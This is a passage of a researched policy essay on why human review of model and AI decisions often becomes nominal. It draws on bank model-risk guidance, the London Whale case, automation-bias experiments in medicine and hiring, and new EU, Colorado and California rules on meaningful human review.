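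SR 11-7 covered most of these mistakes. The agencies had recommended testing a changed model and its predecessor against the same outcomes, and had warned that spreadsheets are particularly prone to model risk. They said that if a validation found significant deficiencies, the bank should forbid the model or allow it only under very tight constraints until it had fixed them. JPMorgan had separate, qualified reviewers with the power to reject a model, so its formal structure would have seemed adequate. But the reviewers lacked the influence to make the trading office finish the repairs, and perhaps the backing to resist its deadline.

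Saving staff time is a poor explanation for what happened, because comparing the two models would probably have taken a few days. The bank bore the $6.2 billion loss itself, so it had a far stronger reason to check the model than any plausible fine could have created. But the people who wanted a lower number were under pressure to get back within the limit, and the money at risk wasn't theirs. Employees' incentives can differ from their firm's, which is a good argument for asking about the reviewer's position and pay as well as raising the penalty on her employer.

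It's less clear that a better review would have prevented the loss. The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits in the first four months of 2012. Managers who tolerated those breaches might also have ignored an accurate VaR, or raised the limit again.

The task force was also not neutral. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 113-96, Volume 1* (2013) lists its head, Michael Cavanagh, among the witnesses as co-chief executive of JPMorgan's corporate and investment bank. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, mocked the task force's report for agreeing with chief executive Jamie Dimon about Dimon's own role. But the bank had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing spreadsheet error, so the report's account of the model is easier to believe than its assessment of Dimon.

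### When the whole bank gains from a lenient model

The traders' model hurt JPMorgan, but a bank can benefit from errors in other models. Under international rules known as Basel II, many large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against their loans. The safer the loans look in the model, the less capital the bank needs. The developers, validators and executives all work for a company that gains from a low estimate of risk.

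Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied what happened when German banks began using such models in 2007. The 2016 version of *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* reports that the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. Loans under the new approach defaulted more often than loans under the old one, yet needed less capital. The banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests that loan officers knew about risk the official models missed. The version published in 2022 adds that banks with more to gain understated risk more.

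Matthew Plosser and João Santos found a similar pattern in the United States. Banks often share large loans, so the two economists could compare different banks' estimates of the same borrower's risk. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2018), they report that banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates.

These results fit an incentive explanation much better than one based on incompetence, since honest mistakes shouldn't depend on how much a bank would gain from them. They also suggest that effective challenge has a limit, because separating validators from developers can't remove a motive that the whole bank shares. Someone outside the bank has to check too, and even that may not be enough, since the bias appeared in Germany even though supervisors had to approve the models before banks could use them. Neither study measured how good the banks' validators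 were, so they don't show whether the bias would have been worse without validators.

### What replaced the 2011 guidance

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. The new guidance keeps the term "effective challenge" but changes its meaning.

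| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **What effective challenge needs** | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, independence, and standing and influence |
| **Reviewers' incentives** | Separation from developers, pay tied to the quality of validation, a supportive culture | Misaligned incentives appear once, as an example of a conflict of interest |
| **Signs of influence** | Authority, rank and a record of models changed after validation | Standing and influence, without examples |
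| **Overrides** | Banks should track and analyse them | No mention |
| **Most relevant to** | Banks with at least $1 billion in assets | Banks with more than $30 billion |
| **Generative and agentic AI** | No mention | Outside the guidance |

The $1 billion figure comes from the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance may still be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models.

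Replacing incentives with independence is a significant change because an independent validator has no reason to approve a bad model, but also no particular reason to search hard for its flaws. The 2011 text addressed the second problem by recommending that banks reward critical work, while the new one doesn't mention pay.

The new guidance also covers less. It defines model risk as potential "adverse financial consequences", while the 2011 definition included adverse consequences in general. Simple rule-based software no longer counts as a model, so a rule that rejects applicants who have been self-employed for less than two years would fall outside the guidance. At the same time, the OCC withdrew a 1997 bulletin on how examiners should assess credit scoring models.

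Neither text has the force of a regulation, but the agencies now promise that failing to follow the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Examiners use such criticism to demand changes from banks without going to court. In a footnote, the agencies keep the power to act if poor management of models breaks the law or amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice.

### Less box-ticking or less pressure?

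The argument for the new approach is that SR 11-7 had produced nominal review. Orrick reports that the old guidance led banks to invest heavily in periodic validation, documentation and organisational structures, and that the industry and the OCC thought it was being applied more rigidly than intended. In 2011 the agencies had called for a review of each model at least once a year, but said the review could simply confirm earlier work. By 2025 the OCC felt it had to tell community banks that they didn't have to validate every model annually. A validator who has to finish 200 reports by December may have little time to examine the model that poses the greatest risk to the bank.

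On this view, a bank should be free to monitor a minor model lightly and examine an important one thoroughly. The new guidance says that the quality of validation depends on its rigour and effectiveness "rather than on organizational structure". JPMorgan's experience supports this, since its separate review group approved the faulty model. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* adds that SR 11-7 addressed the danger of using bad models, and that SR 26-2 also recognises the danger of not using models.

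Critics can accept most of this and still worry about the missing pressure. Suppose the invented lender replaced its €204,000 validation team with a contractor who writes a €20,000 report and changes nothing. It would save €184,000 a year and let through 500 more errors. If each error cost it €300, it would pay out another €150,000 and still be €34,000 ahead. An examiner who could make the lender redo the work would easily wipe out that gain. If each error also cost the lender €600 in bad debts, the extra errors would cost it €450,000 in total. Using the contractor would then leave it €266,000 worse off, so it would have a financial reason to keep the team even without an examiner.

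The loss of pressure therefore matters most for models whose mistakes harm people outside the bank, such as borrowers wrongly refused loans. Defining model risk only in terms of financial consequences gives a bank little extra reason to look for those mistakes.

The agencies also dropped some useful evidence along with the paperwork. They could have kept checking whether a bank had withdrawn or repaired models because a validator objected, and dropped the rest. That history is harder to fake than compliance with a fixed validation schedule, which a bank can meet without thinking.

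In August 2026 the OCC and FDIC made a similar change, adopting standards that direct examiners towards material financial risks and limit how far back they look (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* describes this as a move away from concerns about process and documentation. Weak validation is usually a process problem until the model fails. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap these limits because of the risks from AI.

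Banks' internal auditors could do some of the supervisors' work. But in *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* (Xiao, 2026), risk managers say that substituting auditors for supervisors could compromise the auditors' independence. Auditors also share the bank's interest in a low capital requirement.

Nobody can yet know which side is right, because the new guidance is less than eight months old. A useful test would be whether validators at large banks reject or restrict fewer models after April 2026, and whether the models they approve perform worse. If rejections and restrictions fall but performance holds up, the old guidance mostly produced paperwork.

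### Generative AI

The April guidance covers a statistical model that scores the plumber's application, but not a language model that reads his bank statements and recommends a decision. The agencies left out generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) as "novel and rapidly evolving", and told banks to rely on their general risk management for these systems. In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, the agencies promised to ask soon for information about how banks use AI. They don't appear to have issued that request by early December.

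By June, bank examiners had begun asking about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, an umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026).

In November the OCC (2026) gave its own examiners a framework for "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. It suggests that controls could be stricter where a failure could have worse consequences. A simple agent that can move money may need closer control than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The framework covers both human review and independent challenge. But the OCC says it creates no expectations for banks, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory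 Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that a bank may adjust how independent its checks are for each use.

Morrison Foerster's summary also includes the framework's definitions of two kinds of human control. A human in the loop generally reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it. A human on the loop monitors the system and has the authority and "practical ability" to intervene. These resemble Baum and Laux's gate and switch. As summarised, only the second definition mentions whether the person can affect the outcome, so a clerk who approves a refusal in five seconds might well fit the first.

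The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework, and states in a footnote that the content was "reviewed, edited, and approved by a human". That sentence doesn't show how long the human spent on it.

### The British alternative

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its expectations in supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. The statement applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital, which is where Behn and colleagues found that German banks understated risk. It calls for independent validation and effective challenge, as SR 11-7 does, and it doesn't exclude AI.

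SS1/23 also expects each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for model risk. British regulators can fine or ban senior managers personally, so this gives an incentive to someone who can hire validators and back them against a trading desk. At JPMorgan, such a person might have insisted that the office automate its spreadsheets before using the new model. But a British senior manager can defend herself by showing that she took reasonable steps, and a thick file of validation reports would help her do that even if nobody had acted on them.

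Even banks that take validation seriously may struggle to apply it to AI agents, which can change often and act in ways that are hard to predict. At Bank of England roundtables in February 2026, firms warned that traditional validation "wouldn't be sustainable" as agents multiply, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026). They also thought the idea of a human in the loop was harder to apply to agents, and urged a shift towards testing, monitoring and limits on what systems can do. The firms would save money if regulators agreed, but their concern about scale is reasonable, because an agent could take more actions in a morning than a team of reviewers could properly check in a day.

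## How much nominal review comes from incentives, and how much from human limits?

The 2011 bank guidance listed incentives and competence separately, because a reviewer may want to find a mistake and still be unable to. Better incentives will help if reviewers miss errors because they have no reason to look for them, but if reviewers are already looking hard, a fine only makes the firm pay for more checking.

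At the invented lender, ten-minute reviews catch 1,200 of the 2,000 annual errors, and glances catch only 20. The lender's refusal to pay for more review time therefore explains 1,180 missed errors, and the limits of careful clerks explain the other 800. If careful clerks caught only 5% of errors, or 100, careful review would prevent only 80 more errors than glancing. It would still cost €991,667 more, or about €12,400 for each extra error prevented, and each error does only €3,000 of harm. A regulator who used fines to force careful review on this lender would then leave society about €750,000 a year worse off.

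### Doctors who had time to check

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Participants could replay each recording as often as they liked. An AI also classified each one, and the researchers told participants it had been 96% accurate in testing. In fact, they had set it to get nine of the first ten recordings right, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

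When the AI got nine out of ten answers right, participants scored 81%, less than the 90% they would have scored by copying it. When it got everything wrong, they caught 58% of its mistakes and so scored 58%, since each question had only two possible answers. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants reported noticing that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes.

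Half of the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. This technique, called cognitive forcing, is supposed to stop people from anchoring on the AI's answer, but it didn't help. These participants' unaided accuracy stayed roughly level, but they abandoned some of their correct answers when the AI's answer was different. In the last round, 52% of their final answers were correct, compared with 65% for participants who saw the AI's answer first. In the earlier experiment, mock jurors judged a radiologist less negligent for reading a scan before seeing the AI's result. A hospital that adopted that routine might gain legal protection without improving its diagnoses.

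The participants were volunteers with no patients at risk, so they may not have tried as hard as they would at work. Nearly half had no professional experience. The AI also failed faster than a real system probably would. In the last round, the picture of the sound came from a different recording, which may have confused participants.

The experiment on torn knee ligaments, which *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites as a failure of oversight, is more encouraging when we look at all its results. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals diagnosed the same 200 knees twice, once alone and once with an AI, at least two weeks apart. Their accuracy was 87.2% alone and 96.4% with the AI. In only 132 of 8,000 readings, clinicians who had been right alone went wrong after seeing wrong advice, which was put down to automation bias, while in 833 they corrected their errors after seeing good advice.

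The clinicians also improved on the AI, which was right in about 91% of readings. They ended up with the correct diagnosis in about two-thirds of the cases it got wrong. They had some advantages over the participants in the heart study: the screen displayed the AI's confidence and the patient's history, and the researchers had shown them examples of its mistakes. Even so, wrong advice misled them most often when the AI's stated confidence was low. In interviews afterwards, they denied that it had misled them at all, which is a reason not to rely on reviewers' own accounts of their independence. (Two of the researchers worked for an AI company, and three people on the team had a patent on the model.)

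*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists did much worse. They rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
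|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Skill matters, since the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced. But all three experience groups performed almost identically when the suggestions were right. A hospital whose AI is usually right could therefore replace experienced radiologists with inexperienced ones and see little change in overall accuracy until the AI failed.

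Training doesn't fully protect people from bad advice either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. According to a newsletter by Patel, physicians scored 84.9% when the advice was sound and 73.3% when it contained planted errors in half of their cases. The trial had no untrained comparison group and didn't test whether stronger incentives would have helped, so it can't establish Patel's conclusion that automation bias is a problem of neurobiology, not education.

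People may not learn from a system's failures, either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. In one experiment the recommended treatment did nothing, and according to Digital Health Insights the doctors didn't notice this from their patients' results. They seemed no better than lay people at spotting the AI's errors.

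In the heart, knee and mammography experiments, people who were actually looking caught about 20% to 67% of the AI's mistakes. If nominal reviewers catch almost none, better incentives might help them catch a similar share in tasks like these, and the rest would need a different remedy. This range is very rough. The AIs in these experiments also made far more mistakes than a hospital would normally tolerate, and people may be less alert when mistakes are rare.

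### The cost of overruling a good system

Careful reviewers can also overturn correct decisions. Participants in the first round of the heart study scored only 81%, so they must have rejected at least 9.5% of the AI's correct answers. The lender's figures assumed that its clerks never make this mistake. If clerks wrongly overturned just over 1.2% of the lender's 98,000 correct decisions, they would create 1,200 errors, as many as they caught.

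Some critics therefore argue that a human reviewer adds noise when an AI consistently outperforms people, as *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* explains. On this view, a clerk who approves an accurate system's decisions without checking them may do less damage than one who second-guesses them. In lending, though, mistakenly overriding a refusal may harm the applicant less than mistakenly refusing a loan. If clerks reviewed only refusals, their mistaken overrides would give loans to people who couldn't repay them, and the lender would bear much of the cost.

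### Professionals paid by results

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested reviewers who had a financial reason to choose well. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment. First, 528 people added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much borrowed money to return. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy chose whom to "hire" or "lend to" from 12 pairs of these people. The professionals' pay depended on how many sums one of the people they chose had solved or how much money that person had returned.

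About a third of the professionals worked alone. Another third worked with a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest worked with a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had.

Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. But they chose the applicant the AI strongly recommended only about 55% of the time, little better than chance, and earned no more than the professionals who worked alone. They followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Professionals working alone had favoured women, while those with the generic AI favoured men.

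So these professionals didn't rubber-stamp the AI's advice, but their review didn't remove its bias. The payments were small, averaging about €6.00 for the human resources staff and €4.40 for the bankers. Everyone's pay depended on results, so the experiment can't show how they would have behaved on a flat fee.

Interviews with 13 participants suggest another explanation for poor review. They said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. A clerk with ten minutes, the plumber's bank statements and good intentions might still let the refusal stand, however much she is paid, because nobody has told her how the bank wants to treat seasonal income. A page of instructions might solve that problem.

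People sometimes defer to a biased hiring tool. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a University of Washington experiment in which participants picked three of five candidates to interview, and their choices reflected the racial bias of a simulated AI. Both experiments weaken the hope that a human reviewer will remove discrimination, but they conflict on whether reviewers usually defer too much or too little.

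### Does a reason to check change what reviewers do?

In *Automation Bias*, a classic aviation psychology study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights on which the automation sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not they had been made so, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But conscientious people probably both feel more accountable and check more, so the feeling may not have caused the checking.

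Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) got a better result in a later experiment, which a thesis by Wilkins cites as evidence that accountability can improve performance. They varied what students had to answer for, and those accountable for their accuracy or overall performance showed less automation bias. Cigna's scorecards measured speed, and this experiment suggests that what an employer measures matters.

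Incentives may also determine whether other remedies work. Spatola cites a Stanford analysis that found explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when using the explanation is easier than doing the task without help and people have a meaningful incentive to check. If a bank gave its clerks a clear explanation of each score but paid them by the file, the explanations might do very little to reduce over-reliance.

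According to RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, Dratsch also thinks that making users feel accountable for their decisions can reduce automation bias, though his mammography experiment didn't test this. But accountability can backfire if it punishes people for disagreeing with the machine. Malpractice suits may do this, according to Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026).

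This evidence gives fairly weak support to the idea that better incentives would fix human review. Holding people accountable for accuracy seems to help, but the results are mixed, and the aviation experiments are more than 20 years old. The lender can't use any of this evidence to estimate how many more errors its clerks would catch for an extra €1,000 in bonuses.

### Limits that a firm creates

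A reviewer's limits can also result from her employer's incentives. According to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, heavy workloads, complex tasks and time limits make automation bias more likely, and no remedy reliably removes it. A clerk with five seconds per file can't review each one properly, however motivated she is. But her employer chose that time limit, and a fine could persuade the employer to allow more time.

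Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of automation erodes the skills that oversight requires. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one step after another stop paying attention to what they are approving. They want employers to rotate reviewers and give them ways to keep up their skills, but both measures cost money and produce nothing a customer can see.

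A firm that cuts practice to save money today may therefore have reviewers in five years who fail even when they try. An investigator who tested them then would find a human limit, but the firm's earlier cost-cutting would have caused it.

### Green's argument against oversight policies

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* makes the best-known case that nominal review comes from human limits. The policies he surveyed restrict solely automated decisions, require that officials be free to override an algorithm, or require human input to be "meaningful". Green argues that all of them assume, without evidence, that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong.

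The research he reviews suggests otherwise. People defer to bad advice, reject good advice and sometimes bring in their own biases when they override it. Explanations and training, which policymakers often count on to make oversight meaningful, had not reliably solved these problems.

Green then argues that such policies do harm by legitimising flawed systems. Suppose an algorithm is too unreliable to decide on its own who receives a benefit. An agency can still adopt it by promising that an official will check each result. If the official can't do that, the promise gives the public a false sense of security, and the agency and its supplier can blame her when something goes wrong. Green would instead require agencies to justify using the algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before adopting the system.

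Green's argument implies that even a well-funded agency with conscientious staff would fail, so it leaves less room for better incentives to help than the cost argument does. His claim about legitimacy is harder to prove than his claim about ability. To confirm it, we would need to know which systems agencies would have rejected or repaired if they couldn't have pointed to a human reviewer.

### Where human review has helped

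The best reply to Green is that reviewers don't have to be reliable to be useful. Schlicker and colleagues propose judging success by whether people and AI together do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people alone. The clinicians reading knee scans met both standards. Participants in the heart study did worse than the AI in the first round and worse than unaided people in the later rounds.

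In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault gave staff who screen child abuse reports some incorrect risk scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in 2020 that the staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* also mentions child welfare experts who corrected bad algorithmic advice and drivers who took over when their self-driving cars got into danger. The same article describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice.

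These results may differ because some reviewers had information the machine lacked. The Allegheny staff could consider what the caller had told them, and the knee clinicians could read the patient's history. In the heart study, participants had little besides the recording to check when the AI disagreed with them. If so, a clerk with the plumber's bank statements has a fair chance of catching an error, while one who sees only the score and its stated reasons doesn't. This explanation is a guess based on a few very different tasks, but a bank could easily test it.

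Green could accept all of these examples and still object to the policies. The examples show that review can work in particular places, but requiring it everywhere means relying on it in places where nobody has tested it. W. Nicholson Price, a law professor, reaches a similar conclusion about medicine. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), he wants developers to test medical AI with minimal oversight by clinicians, and experts to check random samples once it is in use. A system that is safe only with an attentive doctor would then have to improve before a busy hospital could use it.

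### How to tell the causes apart

If an auditor finds that a bank's clerks almost never change a refusal, the clerks may have little incentive to review carefully, they may be unable to, or the system may be very accurate. Each explanation should leave different evidence.

| What the auditor checks | Weak incentives | Inability | A system that is usually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time spent on each file** | Too short to read it | Long enough to read it | Short or long |
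| **Seeded cases at the normal pace** | Clerks miss even obvious errors | Clerks catch obvious errors but miss subtle ones | Clerks catch most errors |
| **Seeded cases with more time and a reward for accuracy** | Clerks catch many more | Clerks catch few more | Clerks had few left to catch |
| **Correct files mixed in with the seeded cases** | Clerks approve nearly all of them | Clerks may overturn some of them | Clerks approve nearly all of them |
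| **Expert review of approved decisions** | Finds many errors | Finds many errors | Finds few errors |
| **Where errors get through** | Mostly where the bank doesn't bear the loss | Mostly in difficult cases, whoever bears the loss | Few anywhere |

Sometimes review is so fast, as at Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim, that a doctor's ability to read a medical record hardly matters. More often, incentives and human limits will both contribute. Suppose the bank's clerks catch 5 of 100 seeded errors at their usual pace and 55 when they have ten minutes per file and a bonus for accuracy. Incentives and time would then account for 50 of the 95 errors they had missed. Catching the other 45 would require better information, clearer instructions, more skilled staff or different software.

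A short trial can still make lost skills look like a human limit. If the clerks have spent years clicking "confirm", a week with more time and a bonus won't restore their skills. The auditor could give the same files to people who still assess loans without the software. If these people catch far more errors than the clerks, the task is possible, and the bank has let its reviewers lose the ability to do it.

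## Do newer laws that define real review change the incentive?

Lawmakers in the EU, Colorado and California have recently defined proper review in law. A definition changes a firm's incentives only if it clearly excludes a five-second approval and someone can prove that the approval took five seconds. Four recent sets of rules differ on these points.

| | Could a five-second approval comply? | Who must prove what the reviewer did? | Applies from |
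|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26** | Possibly, if the reviewer is trained and able to overrule the system | The regulator | 2 December 2027 |
| **Colorado's SB 26-189** | No, but the firm owes a review only when someone asks | The firm, if it claims that software didn't influence the decision | 1 January 2027 |
| **California's privacy regulations** | No | The regulator | 1 January 2027 |
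| **California's SB 947, on discipline and dismissal** | No | The Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor | 1 July 2027 |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the developer and the deployer. Article 14 requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that overseers can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

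These duties mainly require firms to enable oversight rather than exercise it. The bank needs a clerk who could overturn the plumber's refusal, but neither Article specifies how closely she must look at his file before letting the refusal stand. A regulator using a checklist can confirm only that the firm has enabled oversight. The Act comes closest to requiring actual review for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Before a deployer acts on a match, two competent people must generally verify it separately.

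A trained clerk with a working "reject" button might therefore satisfy the Act while confirming each refusal in five seconds. A regulator could argue that "support" includes enough time, or that the developer's instructions call for a proper check of every refusal. But the regulator would have to prove its case, because the Act contains no presumption that oversight is careless.

The hypothetical lender's cheapest response would be to send its part-time clerk on a two-day course, at a cost of €960 in her time, put her authority in writing, and have her keep reviewing at the same pace. The lender would have more paperwork but would catch few, if any, more errors.

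The lender doesn't have to do even that until 2 December 2027, when the postponed duties take effect. A private firm can also avoid those duties after that date by using a system that was already on the market, unless the system's design changes significantly. The delay gives lenders another 16 months to buy software that may never have to meet Article 14.

### Colorado's presumption

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, approved in May 2026, covers software that "materially influences" important decisions in areas such as lending, hiring and housing. Software materially influences a decision if its output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome.

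If the bank's software is covered, the bank must describe the software's role to the plumber within 30 days of refusing him. He can then ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained and have the authority to override the decision. She must consider the relevant primary evidence available, have enough information to understand the main factors behind the software's output, and not default to that output. A clerk who never opens the plumber's bank statements fails this test, even if the bank calls her a reviewer.

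But the bank owes the plumber this review only if he asks, and only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If the clerk who handled the original refusal truly made up her own mind, the software may not have materially influenced the decision, and the bank would then owe him neither the explanation nor the review. The Act's threshold rule is therefore much like GDPR Article 22, and it gives firms a similar incentive to claim that a person decided.

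Rules that the state's attorney general adopted on 19 November make that claim harder to sustain. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the text. Under Rule 6.2, the state presumes that a score, ranking, classification or recommendation about a person materially influenced the decision if the deployer reviewed it before or during the decision. An employer can rebut this with evidence that the person deciding analysed substantial information besides the output, and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. Evidence that the employer made a decision that went against the output also counts.

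In an example in Rule 6.3, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews the candidates and looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because she saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. The employer can't rebut the presumption if she simply hires the top name on a ranked list.

The attorney general's office had considered a stricter standard. Its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (Colorado Department of Law, 2026) offered two options in August. Under the stricter one, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, an employer could rebut the presumption by showing that the reviewer had recorded a judgement before seeing the output. In the view of the privacy law blog Byte Back (2026), firms could more easily use the other option to claim that their tools fell outside the Act. In the adopted example, the manager sees the scores while she is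 deciding, so they may still shape a view that her employer can document as independent. The stricter standard might not have helped much, though, because doctors in the heart-sound experiment who had to answer before seeing the AI's answer did no better.

### How a firm in Colorado might respond

Suppose the invented lender operates in Colorado. Without the presumption, it would face the same choice as in Britain. It could click through every application for €8,333 a year, or accept that the Act applies and spend about €40,000 on reviews and explanations for the 1% of applicants who ask for them.

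With the presumption, the lender also needs evidence of what its clerks did. Even if they only pasted in a standard note, and this brought the time per file to 30 seconds, nominal review would cost €50,000 in total, more than accepting that the Act applied.

But the lender still wouldn't pay €1,000,000 for substantive review of every file. It would do better to stop paying clerks for nominal review, let the software decide, and review only the 1,000 cases in which the applicant asks. Those applicants might get a better review than before. Under the adopted rules, the lender must confirm a request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI may not assist. Applicants who don't ask would get no review, but they would lose little, because the clerks only glanced at each file for five seconds.

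If more than 1,250 applicants a year asked for a review and an explanation, the pasted notes would be cheaper again. A clerk could make them more convincing by leaving a file open for ten minutes while she worked on others. A hiring manager could interview a few low-scoring candidates each month just to have some decisions that went against the software. Seyfarth, another law firm, warned that the draft rules might require significantly more compliance infrastructure than the statute alone appears to, but employers could build all of it without reading more files.

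Some firms may drop the tool instead. Littler, which advises employers, thinks that in many cases a tool may not be worth its cost if the employer also has to set up human review. It adds that such an employer may have a reasonable argument that review isn't "commercially reasonable". That argument would be weak for the lender, whose ten-minute review costs €10, and stronger for a small employer with hundreds of requests.

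A firm could also keep the software but switch off the score. The Act generally does not cover tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review. A manager who receives summaries without scores has to judge more for herself, which is probably an improvement. But if a summary omits a candidate's best work, she may still reject him, as she might have if the software had given him a low score.

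The Act does limit firms' ability to shift blame by contract. In discrimination cases, it divides fault between the developer and the deployer according to each one's part in the violation, and a contract generally can't make one cover the other's share. A developer therefore can't rely on a contract to pass its share to the deployer whose clerk was supposed to catch the error.

### Who would check in Colorado?

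Only the attorney general can enforce SB 26-189, and the legislature funded 0.4 of a full-time post for the work. Until 2030, he must give a firm notice and 60 days to fix any violation he thinks it can fix before he sues, unless the firm broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. A firm that honestly believes a click counts as review could therefore change nothing until it gets a notice.

As in Britain, applicants who think a clerk made the decision have little reason to complain. The presumption should help the attorney general win cases, but it won't help him find them.

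Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April over the law that SB 26-189 replaced. According to Staney, a court order suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules.

### California's privacy regulations

California's privacy agency defines human involvement more strictly but leaves firms to decide whether they meet the definition. Its regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as human involvement, a reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, must examine it together with whatever else bears on the case, and must have the power to settle or alter the outcome in light of what she finds (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

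A five-second approval fails the second part of the test. But a business that believes its managers pass the test can treat its software as outside the regulations, and the agency would then have to show that the managers fail it. The regulations have no equivalent of Colorado's presumption.

The business also has a good deal to gain from avoiding the regulations. If they apply, it must notify people in advance, explain decisions on request, and either let people opt out of the automated process or let them appeal to someone who can overturn the result. Some hiring and admissions tools are exempt from the last requirement. If 5% of the lender's applicants opted out and each got a ten-minute human decision, those decisions alone would cost €50,000, compared with €8,333 for clicking through every application.

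So the incentive for nominal review is much the same as under Article 22. A cost-minimising firm would probably train its managers to interpret the scores, adopt a written procedure that repeats the three-part test, and leave the managers' caseloads unchanged. British employers who described their hiring software as "decision support" did less than this, and many seem to have believed they complied.

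### What counts as corroboration?

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, covers current workers. It bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies "primarily" on such a system, a human reviewer must first corroborate the output.

*No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026) summarises what law firms say this requires. The reviewer can use managers' evaluations, personnel records, the worker's output, peer reviews or interviews with witnesses. If she can't corroborate the system's output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. Afterwards the worker must receive notice that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated the result. An analysis written for the California Legislature before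 the bill passed described the reviewer's task as an independent investigation.

This rule is more demanding than a right to override because clicking to approve doesn't count as corroboration. But finding evidence for a recommendation is easier than finding out whether it is right. Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a packer because her scanner was idle for too long. Her supervisor finds supporting information in last year's evaluation, which mentions slow work, and attaches it to the file without finding out that the conveyor belt next to her kept breaking down. The ban on misleading output should prevent her dismissal, but only if he looks for an explanation that would clear her.

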